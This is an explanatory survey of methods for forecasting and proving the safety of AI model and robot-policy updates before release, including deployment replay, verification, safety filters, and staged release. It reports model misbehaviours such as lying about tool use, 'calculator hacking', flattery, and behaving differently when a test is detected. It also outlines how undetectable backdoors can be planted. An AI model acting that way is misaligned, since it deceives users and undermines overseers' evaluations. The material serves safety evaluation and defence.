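### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

Replaying conversations doesn't require the weights, because the candidate writes its own replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a method called Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI announced in June 2026.

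Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model with fixed instructions counts the known kinds to forecast how often they will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same procedure counts them in its real replies, so anyone with the data can check the forecast.

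The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools. The team finalised its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the results.

The headline result is that the simulation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%). These cases cover only disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's existing test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right. With so few cases, the simulation's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 99% (95% Wilson interval). Nine of the cases were retrospective, from releases before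 GPT-5.4. When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the existing test.

The one miss among the 13 was sexual content in GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted a fall, but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies. Predicting the size of a rate is harder still, as these results for GPT-5.4 show:

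| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Calculator hacking" means using the web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to have searched for something. The simulation predicted it would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, and its rate was 21 times the forecast. In a retrospective test, the automated audit found this behaviour in GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. The team knew of no other new misbehaviour in the period, so the result is encouraging but limited evidence that the audit works.

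In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as GPT-5.2. It was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 categories, and for 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is an advantage because audits are mainly meant to detect changes, but the team's preregistered prediction that the simulation would beat the simple assumption failed.

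Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. They found this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where a perfect replay should have reproduced the real rates. Using older conversations mattered less and would, on its own, have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5.

Replay also misses rare behaviour. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a product that sends 100 million messages a day, a fault at that rate would occur 500 times a day.

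Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased agent act on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools, and gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network access. A third model compared pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

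Nubank, a bank, screens its customer-service agents in simulation. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that these tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration before they reached customers. In the simulation, tools that would change anything return made-up responses, so the tests don't cover what happens in the bank's own systems.

Outside auditors can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Such replays are much better than no evidence, but older chats contain few examples of the agentic work that people now give these models.

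### When the candidate would have changed what followed

A recorded conversation can fairly test a candidate policy's next reply, but not the turns after it, because the user was responding to a different model. For example, the current policy may have refused a dangerous request, and the user gave up. If the candidate had given a partial answer instead, the user might have asked five more questions, each a little more dangerous. Replaying the record would reveal the partial answer at most, because the record doesn't contain those later questions.

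Deployment Simulation regenerates only one reply, because simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments. That suggests one reply is often enough to estimate how common these 20 behaviours are, but it is weak evidence about harm that builds up slowly. Replay could have shown that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered people, which none of its release evaluations measured, but it could not have shown how a week of flattery would affect them.

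The same problem affects driving records. If the candidate policy would have changed lanes when the recorded car didn't, the recorded positions of nearby cars are wrong from then on, because their drivers would have reacted. A fleet update also changes many cars at once. A policy that leaves slightly smaller gaps may cause no trouble in one car but create traffic jams when every car uses it. Records from the current fleet can't show this. *Ego2Flow* (2026) is a simulated benchmark designed to measure such effects by giving the tested policy to every vehicle, or to about 30% of them.

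A developer needs a simulator or live trials on a small part of the fleet to test anything that depends on how the environment reacts to the policy. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) builds the simulator by training a model on the records to predict the environment's responses. The candidate policy then acts inside this simulator. This avoids enormous importance weights but introduces the model's prediction errors.

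### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave better when it detects a test, so good test results may not reflect how it behaves in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether sessions came from tests or real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of conventional test sessions as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

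The difference also appeared in the model's written reasoning. In 62–76% of alignment tests, which look for deception and cheating, the model reasoned about how it was overseen. It did so in 0.12% of real conversations.

Replay largely removed the difference. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as for real ones. But GPT-5.2 had conducted those conversations itself. A real candidate model has to continue conversations begun by an older model, and might notice that the earlier replies aren't its own. The measurements also depend on models writing down their reasoning, which future models may do less.

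Replay can't replace conventional tests, though, because ordinary users seldom create the high-stakes situations constructed for alignment tests. The tests that are easiest to recognise as tests therefore cover the cases that replay is least likely to contain.

### Simulated robots and real ones

Robot developers increasingly test policies in *world models*, neural networks that generate video of what would happen after each action. This can take far fewer resources than testing on real robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) reproduced an evaluation of eight policies in 100 hours on a single high-end chip, and its ranking closely matched the ranking from real robots. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted success rates differed from real ones by an average of 2.41 percentage points over 90 matched sessions.

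Other comparisons are less reassuring. Two world models in *DexTouch-WM* (2026) had average correlations with real scores of 0.844 and 0.646. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were, though the team ran only five real attempts per task and policy. One likely cause, reported in *DreamTrue* (2026), is that earlier world models often generated a successful grasp when the robot had failed to grasp something. A line fitted to those models' results implies that a policy that never succeeded would score about 9%. DreamTrue's own model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, but this error was measured against a conventional simulator, not physical robots. In a safety test, invented successes hide the failures the test is supposed to find.

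A high correlation can also lead to a bad decision. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) examined 51 correlations from eleven papers on robot evaluation and calculated how much real success a developer could lose, in the worst case, by choosing the policy with the best simulated score on each task. No correlation guaranteed a choice within five points of the best. Even the highest, 0.995, was compatible with a loss of 14.4 points. Typical losses would be smaller, but the papers' readers can't tell whether they face a typical loss or the worst case. With 15 or more policies, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing about the choice. A simulator can achieve a high correlation largely by predicting which tasks are hard, even if it compares policies poorly.

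Robot papers often report a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation. It averages the largest gaps in real performance between policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order on each task. Viola shows that this measure is a better guide to choosing a policy for each task. But a fleet with a shared policy has to choose one policy for all its tasks, and even a perfect score can be misleading for that choice.

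Suppose the candidate is really 30 points better than the current policy on one task and 5 points worse on two others, for an average lead of 6.7 points. A simulator might show it 5 points ahead on the first task and 20 behind on each of the others. The simulator ranks the two policies correctly on every task, but its average puts the candidate 11.7 points behind. Viola therefore recommends publishing the full tables of real and simulated results, or at least each policy's real and simulated averages.

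A comparison from last month's policies may also not hold for the next candidate, which could exploit simulator errors that earlier policies never encountered. In a similar way, the search in Ma and Wu's pushing task inflated the simulated success rate by about 41 points. Physical trials remain the only direct check. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes RoboColosseum, which plans to offer 10,000 hours of tests on more than 100 robots and publish every attempt. The failed attempts would be especially useful for checking whether a simulator can reproduce them.

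## Proving what an update cannot change

Unlike trials, a proof can rule out failures in situations that nobody has tried. Some proofs cover a range of weights before training starts, and others cover a single snapshot afterwards. A developer can also prove something about a separate component that limits what any policy can do, instead of about the policy itself. These approaches differ greatly in how much of the proof still holds after the next update.

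### A region of safe weights

A *certified region* is a set of weight values with a proof that every policy in the set meets a stated requirement. Updates that stay inside the region need no new proof. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a set a *locally invariant domain*. It is a connected set T that contains the current weights θ and satisfies

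E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

Here φ is a penalty, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average runs over the situations x and correct answers y of an old task, and δ is the highest average penalty the developer will accept. A T containing only the current weights would qualify but leave no room to learn, so the team looks for the largest T it can find.

Searching over regions of weights of every possible shape is intractable. The simplest alternative is a box, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. Suppose a policy brakes in some situation if 2w₁ − w₂ is positive, and the current weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5. If w₁ may change by up to 0.3 in either direction and w₂ by up to 0.4, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.7 − 0.9 = 0.5, which is still positive, so every policy in the box brakes in that situation.

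For a real network, software does the same arithmetic layer by layer, tracking the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron. This method, *interval bound propagation*, takes at most four times as much computing as running the network normally. An optimiser enlarges the box, and a penalty applies whenever the worst case breaks the requirement. The team then checks the finished box separately, because the optimiser may make it slightly too large.

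Training can use any method and any data. After each step, software *projects* the new weights into the box by moving each weight outside its limits to the nearest limit. If training proposes w₁ = 1.6 and w₂ = 0.6, the result is w₁ = 1.3 and w₂ = 0.6. With several old tasks, the weights must stay in the overlap of all their boxes. If a second task allows w₁ from 0.9 to 1.5 and w₂ from 0.4 to 1.2, the overlap allows w₁ from 0.9 to 1.3 and w₂ from 0.4 to 0.9. Each further task either shrinks this space or leaves it unchanged.

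A box also excludes many safe policies. For example, the weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1 give a score of 3 but lie far outside the box. A *zonotope* is roughly a box with slanted sides, so it could let w₂ rise further when w₁ rises too. The framework allows zonotopes, but the algorithm Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues work out in detail uses boxes.

This approach suits fleets because the guarantee doesn't depend on where an update came from. A poisoned contribution can't push the policy out of the region, though it can still do harm that the requirement doesn't cover. Boxes also work with federated averaging, because if every instance keeps its weights inside the box, their average is inside it too.

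### How much learning is lost

The guarantee can make a policy very bad at learning. In one experiment by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, a small network learned to recognise one pair of handwritten digits, then learned another pair while staying inside the certified region. It had to tell all the digits apart without knowing which pair an image came from. Its accuracy on the new pair was only 20%.

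This rose to 39% when the team froze the 5% of weights that mattered most for the old digits and computed the region for the rest. They got up to 73% by first looking at some data from the new task and leaving room in the weights that task would need, but a fleet developer may not know what the next task will be. Results varied a lot between runs. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

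With larger models, the team updated only the final layer of an image classifier and, for hate-speech detectors, a single layer on top of a language model's frozen text representation. The detectors sometimes matched an unconstrained baseline on new datasets while keeping a useful guarantee on the old one. The team says the method can handle models of any size, but these results don't show that it would work if a developer updated all of a large model's weights.

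The main obstacle is that interval bounds get looser as networks get deeper. If a neuron's value h lies between 1 and 3, then h − h is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent and gives a range from −2 to 2. Such errors build up across layers, so the early layers of a deep network may have almost no room to change. *InTAct* (2025) tries to avoid this by protecting the ranges of neurons' activity in each layer, rather than ranges of weights.

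A guarantee about average accuracy also depends on a sample, so the developer has to leave a margin for sampling error, as in an admission test. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 cases and a 5% risk that the error exceeds it. The cases must be ones the developer didn't use to choose the region.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) avoids sampling by listing every situation in which some action is dangerous. Its certified region guarantees that the policy's most probable action is safe in all of them. The proof requires the safe actions to have a total probability above M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed situation. If M is two, the total must exceed two thirds, so at least one safe action has a probability above one third and every unsafe action has a probability below one third.

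They tested this on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid of 16 squares without falling into holes. The agent learned one map and then trained on another with the holes in different places. The table gives averages over ten runs:

| Training on the new map | Dangerous squares handled safely, old map | Safe attempts, old map | Reward, old map | Reward, new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
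| No constraint | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Certified region | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The first row shows that averages can mislead. The unconstrained policy still acted safely on 88% of the dangerous squares, but it was on course for a hole in 90% of attempts.

On Frozen Lake the guarantee did not reduce the agent's performance, but on a grid of 64 squares the agent did slightly worse on the new map. In a second game, where the agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, its reward on the old map fell from 1.96 to 0.91 even though it remained safe. The region protects only what the requirement covers, so a robot could keep its safety guarantee and lose much of its ability to do its job. The proof also needs a finite list of situations, which a robot with cameras does not have, and a policy that always takes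 its most probable action.

### Verifying one snapshot

If no certified region is available, a developer can try to verify each new snapshot, with the weights fixed and the inputs varying. For example, a tiny network might take an input x between −1 and 1 and add the outputs of two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), to produce a speed command that must never exceed 1.5.

Each of the two neurons has a value between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between 0 and 2 and the proof fails. But the neurons are never active together. If the verifier splits the inputs at 0, one neuron is always 0 in each half, the sum is at most 1, and the proof succeeds. This method is called *branch and bound*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the strongest tools combine it with tighter bounds and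 run it on graphics chips.

The proof is difficult because there are so many cases. Many neural networks use neurons called ReLUs, which output max(0, z). Each ReLU is either off, and outputs zero, or on, and outputs z. The rest of the problem is easy once we know which neurons are on, but n neurons have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

Clever shortcuts help in practice, but probably no method is fast for every network. Deciding whether some input breaks a requirement is *NP-complete* for ReLU networks, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. The reason is that a network can encode logic puzzles. Let a, b and c be inputs that are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). The neuron

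max(0, c − a − b)

equals 1 exactly when the statement "a or b or not c" is false. One such neuron for each statement, plus a few that reject values between 0 and 1, gives a network that breaks its requirement only if some input makes all the statements true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and with them every other problem in this class.

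*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) included 100 puzzles of this kind, and three tools solved all of them. A problem that is hard in the worst case can therefore still be solved for a particular network.

### What sizes are feasible

The winner of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, achieved these results on some of the benchmarks:

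| Task | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Violation found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Recognising objects as the camera moves | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Classifying small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Generating road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |

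The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how difficult a proof is. The largest networks in the table have only five inputs, and each proof covers a small range of input values. In the camera task, the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The photograph task is harder partly because its designers removed the easiest cases, and each remaining case had a time limit of 100 seconds.

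The aircraft network is the most encouraging example for safety, because it outputs instructions (turn left, turn right and so on) and the tools settled all 186 questions about it. Language models and camera-driven robot policies are much further from this kind of proof. The largest network listed in either year's competition has 138 million weights, and the image transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have only two or three layers.

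Verification tools can also be wrong. On the photograph task, a tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 cases, but α,β-CROWN found violations in 29, so their results conflict on at least 19 cases. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the difference. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that, because of rounding, broke a requirement on one computer but not on another. This matters if a fleet's instances run on different chips.

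The team behind vibecheck, which placed second in the 2026 competition, wrote it in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code. AI coding tools should make verifiers easier to build, but they also make it more important to check the verifiers' results. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that future competitions require tools to output proofs that other software can check.

### Reusing a proof after an update

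A fleet that sends out new weights every few minutes can't start each proof from scratch. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the previous proof's division of the problem into cases, adjusted to favour the splits that helped most. Suppose an update changes the tiny network's output to 1.1 max(0, x) + 0.9 max(0, −x). Splitting at 0 worked in the previous proof, so the verifier only has to recalculate the limits for the two halves. These are 1.1 and 0.9, so the command is still below 1.5.

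The old proof only suggests where to split, so the verifier must still check every case with the new weights. The method also requires the new network to have the same architecture. It should help most after small updates, because a large one may make the old splits useless.

Sometimes a developer can rely on the old proof after an update instead of producing a new one. If the old proof shows that the command never exceeds 1, and a separate calculation shows that the update changes it by at most 0.2 for any allowed input, the new command can't exceed 1.2. A certified region provides this kind of guarantee before the update is made. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) instead reuses work between different questions about one fixed network, which would help an auditor check many requirements on the same snapshot.

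### A safety filter outside the policy

A *safety filter* is a separate component that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that are unsafe. Engineers call the broader approach *runtime assurance*. The filter can be simple enough to prove correct even if the policy has billions of weights.

Consider a car with 20 metres of clear road ahead and brakes that can slow it by 6 m/s every second. A car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, where a is the deceleration. To stop within the clear distance d, it must satisfy

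v² ≤ 2ad = 2 × 6 × 20 = 240,

so the filter has to hold the speed below about 15.5 m/s, or 56 km/h, ignoring reaction time.

The filter also has to account for where the car will be one step later. Suppose it acts every tenth of a second and the car is travelling at 15 m/s. If the car keeps that speed, by the next step it will have only 18.5 metres left, where the limit is 14.9 m/s. The filter must therefore start braking now, although the car is still under the current limit.

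Every metre of full braking reduces v² by at least 12 and reduces 2ad by exactly 12, so once the car satisfies the inequality, full braking keeps it satisfied until the car stops. The filter allows an action only if the inequality will still hold afterwards, and otherwise brakes fully. This proof doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so it holds after every update, including a malicious one.

Its assumptions about the car and the road are much more fragile. This table shows how the safe speed changes when the display says 20 metres but one assumption is wrong:

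| Condition | Safe speed |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 15.5 m/s |
| The sensor overstates the distance by 2 metres | 14.7 m/s |
| The brakes respond after half a second | 12.8 m/s |
| A wet road halves the deceleration | 11.0 m/s |

If the road is wet but the filter still allows 15.5 m/s, the car will hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s. The proof also assumes that the obstacle isn't moving towards the car, that nobody steps into the gap, and that stopping is safe, which it isn't on a level crossing. A developer can use more cautious numbers, but the car will then drive more slowly all the time.

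In a fleet, the most important assumption may be that updates do not change the filter or its sensors. If a neural network estimates the 20 metres from camera images, and the fleet retrains that network too, an update could invalidate the proof without changing the filter's code. The developer would have to freeze the network, verify it again after each update, or measure the distance another way.

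Anisimov and colleagues point out that a filter can hide a policy's loss of safe behaviour. If an update makes the policy brake too late, the filter will correct it and the car will still stop. The developer should therefore count the filter's interventions for each policy version, and treat a sudden rise as a fault even if no car has crashed. The records should also list the action the policy proposed separately from the action the car took. Otherwise, training would credit the policy with the filter's braking.

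Software agents can have filters too, such as a program that blocks every attempt to delete files outside a certain folder, whatever the agent's reasons. Blocking code with subtle security flaws is harder, because nobody has a simple rule that recognises all such code.

### Harms without a formal requirement

A developer can only prove that an update meets a requirement if the requirement is stated mathematically, and many harms have no mathematical definition. For example, no inequality defines the flattery that spread through GPT-4o in April 2025. A developer could train a classifier to recognise flattery and prove something about its score, but the proof would not cover flattery that the classifier missed.

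A language benchmark in the 2025 competition shows how much can be lost when text is turned into numbers for verification. Part of it concerns whether a chatbot recognises that a user is asking if it is human. Its designers generated rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing those lists. The verifier then had to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Across this and a similar medical task, α,β-CROWN proved 433 cases and found violations in 647.

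A proof doesn't cover every way of asking the question, since a new rewording may fall outside the box. Some of the violations may be harmless, because parts of the box may not correspond to any sentence. The verifier settled all 1,080 mathematical questions, but people have to judge how well those represent the original question about chatbots.

Like an admission test, a certified region estimated from samples holds only for the conditions sampled. A larger sample of dry roads narrows the error margin but doesn't show whether the region holds on snow.

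### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Some faults may be impossible to find even when the requirement is clear. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) formally defines a backdoor as undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

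One construction uses *digital signatures*, which anyone can check but only someone with a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model does what the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can only run the model would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The construction assumes that secure signatures exist.

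This backdoor works on any model, but an auditor who can read the weights might notice the signature checker. A second construction, for certain methods that train a model on randomly chosen features, hides the backdoor in the random choices. Even an auditor with the architecture, all the weights and the training data can't detect it efficiently, unless someone finds a fast solution to a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes another attack with this kind of guarantee.

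The theorem also limits verification. If an honest model meets some requirement and its backdoored version does not, a verifier that always answered quickly would tell them apart, so no such verifier can exist if the cryptographic assumption holds. A verifier may still succeed on particular networks. If it proves that a network meets the requirement for every input, no backdoor in that network can break the requirement.

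*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples can't achieve this kind of secrecy. If training can teach the model to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

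This result is reassuring about people who can only press the feedback buttons, but the defender needs examples of the trigger, which may be very hard to get before an attack. The result also doesn't cover attackers who choose the training inputs using a secret key, tamper with the random choices or edit the weights directly. A dishonest employee could do any of these, and an instance that sends weight changes instead of experience has at least some influence over the weights.

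A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, presents methods that do this when the correct answers have a known mathematical structure. In the simplest case, the correct answer is a linear function such as f(x) = 3x. Suppose a backdoored model gives the right answer almost everywhere but returns 100 when x is 7. Instead of asking for f(7), the defender picks a random number r, say 12, and calculates

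f(7 + 12) − f(12) = 57 − 36 = 21.

The trigger never reaches the model, and the answer is correct. The defender chooses r so that each query looks random on its own. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the calculation is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers makes an error less likely. The defender doesn't need to read the weights or know whether there is a backdoor.

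This method repairs one answer at a time. Goldwasser also describes one that takes more computation but removes all backdoors from a model, if the correct labels are close to a function made up mostly of a few strong frequencies. Neither method's assumption obviously fits a driving policy or a coding agent. For example, adding a random image to a camera frame doesn't change the correct steering angle in any simple way.

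A safety filter offers cruder protection, but it requires no such assumption about the correct answers. If a hidden trigger makes the policy accelerate towards a wall, the filter will still brake, as long as the trigger hasn't also distorted the distance sensor's reading.

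## Rare failures, faults common to the fleet, and staged release

A safety filter blocks only the harms that someone has written into its rules. For other harms, a developer has to rely on trials, and some failures are too rare to show up in any practical number of them. A harmful update can therefore pass every test before release. The developer can still control how many instances receive it at first and how long they keep it.

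### How many failure-free trials are enough

Suppose a policy has a probability p of causing a certain harm in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without causing the harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a developer needs enough trials that a policy with a rate of p would get through all of them at most 5% of the time:

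(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, this comes to

n ≈ 3/p.

Ma and Wu's figure of 117 pairs comes from the same calculation with a stricter error limit. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to find what a given number of attempts can show. AgiBot's 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in a working day. Even if one fixed policy had controlled all of them and nobody had been hurt, the developer could conclude only that injuries happen in fewer than about 1 in 3,300 attempts.

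Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applies this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car maker would need 275 million miles without a death to show its cars are at least as safe. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. A commercial fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take 275 days.

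| Claim to establish with 95% confidence | Miles needed | 100 test cars | Fleet of 10,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate below the human rate, if no injuries occur | 3.9 million | 65 days | 4 days |
| Death rate below the human rate, if no deaths occur | 275 million | 12.5 years | 275 days |
| Death rate below the human rate, if one death occurs | 435 million | 20 years | 435 days |
| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 24 years |

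The figures in the last column look manageable for the first three claims, but they describe a fleet that is already carrying passengers. If its cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would kill about three people on average over those 275 days. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledges that it may be impossible to measure safety accurately until very many of these cars are on the road. Much of the evidence about the rarest harms therefore comes only after release.

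Software agents can collect trials much faster. A service with a million sessions a day reaches 3 million in three days. But a person or program has to recognise any harm that occurs in a session. If a checker notices only half of the failures, the developer needs twice as many clean sessions. If the checker never notices a certain kind of security flaw, no number of clean sessions can rule that flaw out.

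### What an update does to the record

All these figures assume that the policy stays the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the argument requires both the system and the way people use it to be unchanged. A learning fleet does not meet the first condition, because every update changes the policy.

Suppose the fleet of 10,000 cars gets a new policy every two weeks and drives 14 million miles on each version. If nobody dies in those miles, the developer can conclude only that the death rate is below about 21 per 100 million miles, which is nearly 20 times the human rate. A developer who restarts the count with each version will never reach 275 million miles.

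Discarding the whole record seems excessive, though, because an update that improves parking probably leaves most motorway driving unchanged. *Conservative Bayesian methods* let a developer keep part of the evidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and revises them as evidence comes in. When failures are very rare, the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, which are mostly guesswork. In the conservative version, the developer specifies only a few beliefs that they can defend, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with those beliefs.

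For example, a developer wants to be 95% sure that a delivery robot's new policy causes an accident in fewer than 1 in 100,000 deliveries. After millions of safe deliveries, they are 95% sure that the old policy's accident rate is at most 1 in a million, and they are also 95% sure that the update hasn't raised it. Each belief has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%. The developer can therefore be at least 90% sure that the new policy's rate is also at most 1 in a million.

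In the worst case, the remaining 10% belongs to a policy with a rate just above 1 in 100,000. Such a policy is unacceptable, but it is harder to expose than a more dangerous one. With s for the rate of 1 in a million and b for 1 in 100,000, the odds that the new policy is acceptable start at 90 to 10. After n deliveries without an accident they are at least

9 · e^((b − s)n),

because a policy with a rate of s is more likely than one with a rate of b to get that far. The developer needs odds of 95 to 5, or 19, which takes about 83,000 deliveries. Starting from nothing, the 3/p rule would require 300,000.

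The saving depends on how confident the developer is about the update:

| Confidence that the update did not raise the rate | Starting confidence in the new policy | Accident-free deliveries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 83,000 |
| 80% | 75% | 205,000 |
| 50% | 45% | 349,000 |

In the last row, the old record saves no work. The old policy's deliveries contain no information about the update, so this confidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a proof that the update can't change certain behaviour, paired comparisons with the old policy, or a long history of similar updates that did no harm. A history is useful only if the next update resembles the earlier ones, and AgiBot's smallest fleets got worse under the same learning procedure that improved the larger ones. The method also assumes that the robots keep working in the same conditions and that their failures are independent.

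### When every instance has the same fault

In a fleet with a shared policy, failures are often not independent. A *common fault* is an error present in every instance because they all run the same policy. Suppose 10,000 instances each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any day. If they fail independently, the fleet has one failure a day on average. It has none on about 37% of days, and more than ten on only about one day in 100 million. The developer soon learns about the fault, and a repair team can plan for it.

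Now suppose all the failures have the same trigger, such as a certain date or an unusual message from a map server. Each instance still fails on one day in 10,000, and the fleet still averages one failure a day. But the fleet runs for about 27 years on average without a failure, and then all 10,000 instances fail at once.

The 3/p rule gives a badly wrong answer here because all the instances meet the trigger together, so a year contains only 365 independent trials. Counted as 3.65 million instance-days, a year without a failure appears to show that the rate is below 1 in 1.2 million. The true rate is more than 100 times higher, and the fleet had a 96% chance of a year without a failure.

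Real faults usually fall between these extremes, since a storm or a set of roadworks affects many instances but not all of them. Even a small correlation matters. If failures in any two instances on the same day have a correlation of ρ, then N instances provide about as much information about the average failure rate as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, a fleet of 10,000 is worth only about 99 independent instances.

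### Waymo's school buses and closed lanes

Waymo's driverless taxis run on shared driving software. Because US law requires Waymo to report safety defects, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has published detailed accounts of several faults. These accounts don't show how much of the software Waymo trained on fleet data and how much engineers wrote by hand, but an update reaches every car either way.

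According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's software already had a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The old feature and the new predictions together caused a fault that the earlier software had not shown, and it was present in all 3,067 driverless cars.

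Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the fault in October while investigating why cars were passing school buses more often. They released a corrected version in stages from 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. By then, police had issued 12 citations, but no car had hit anyone.

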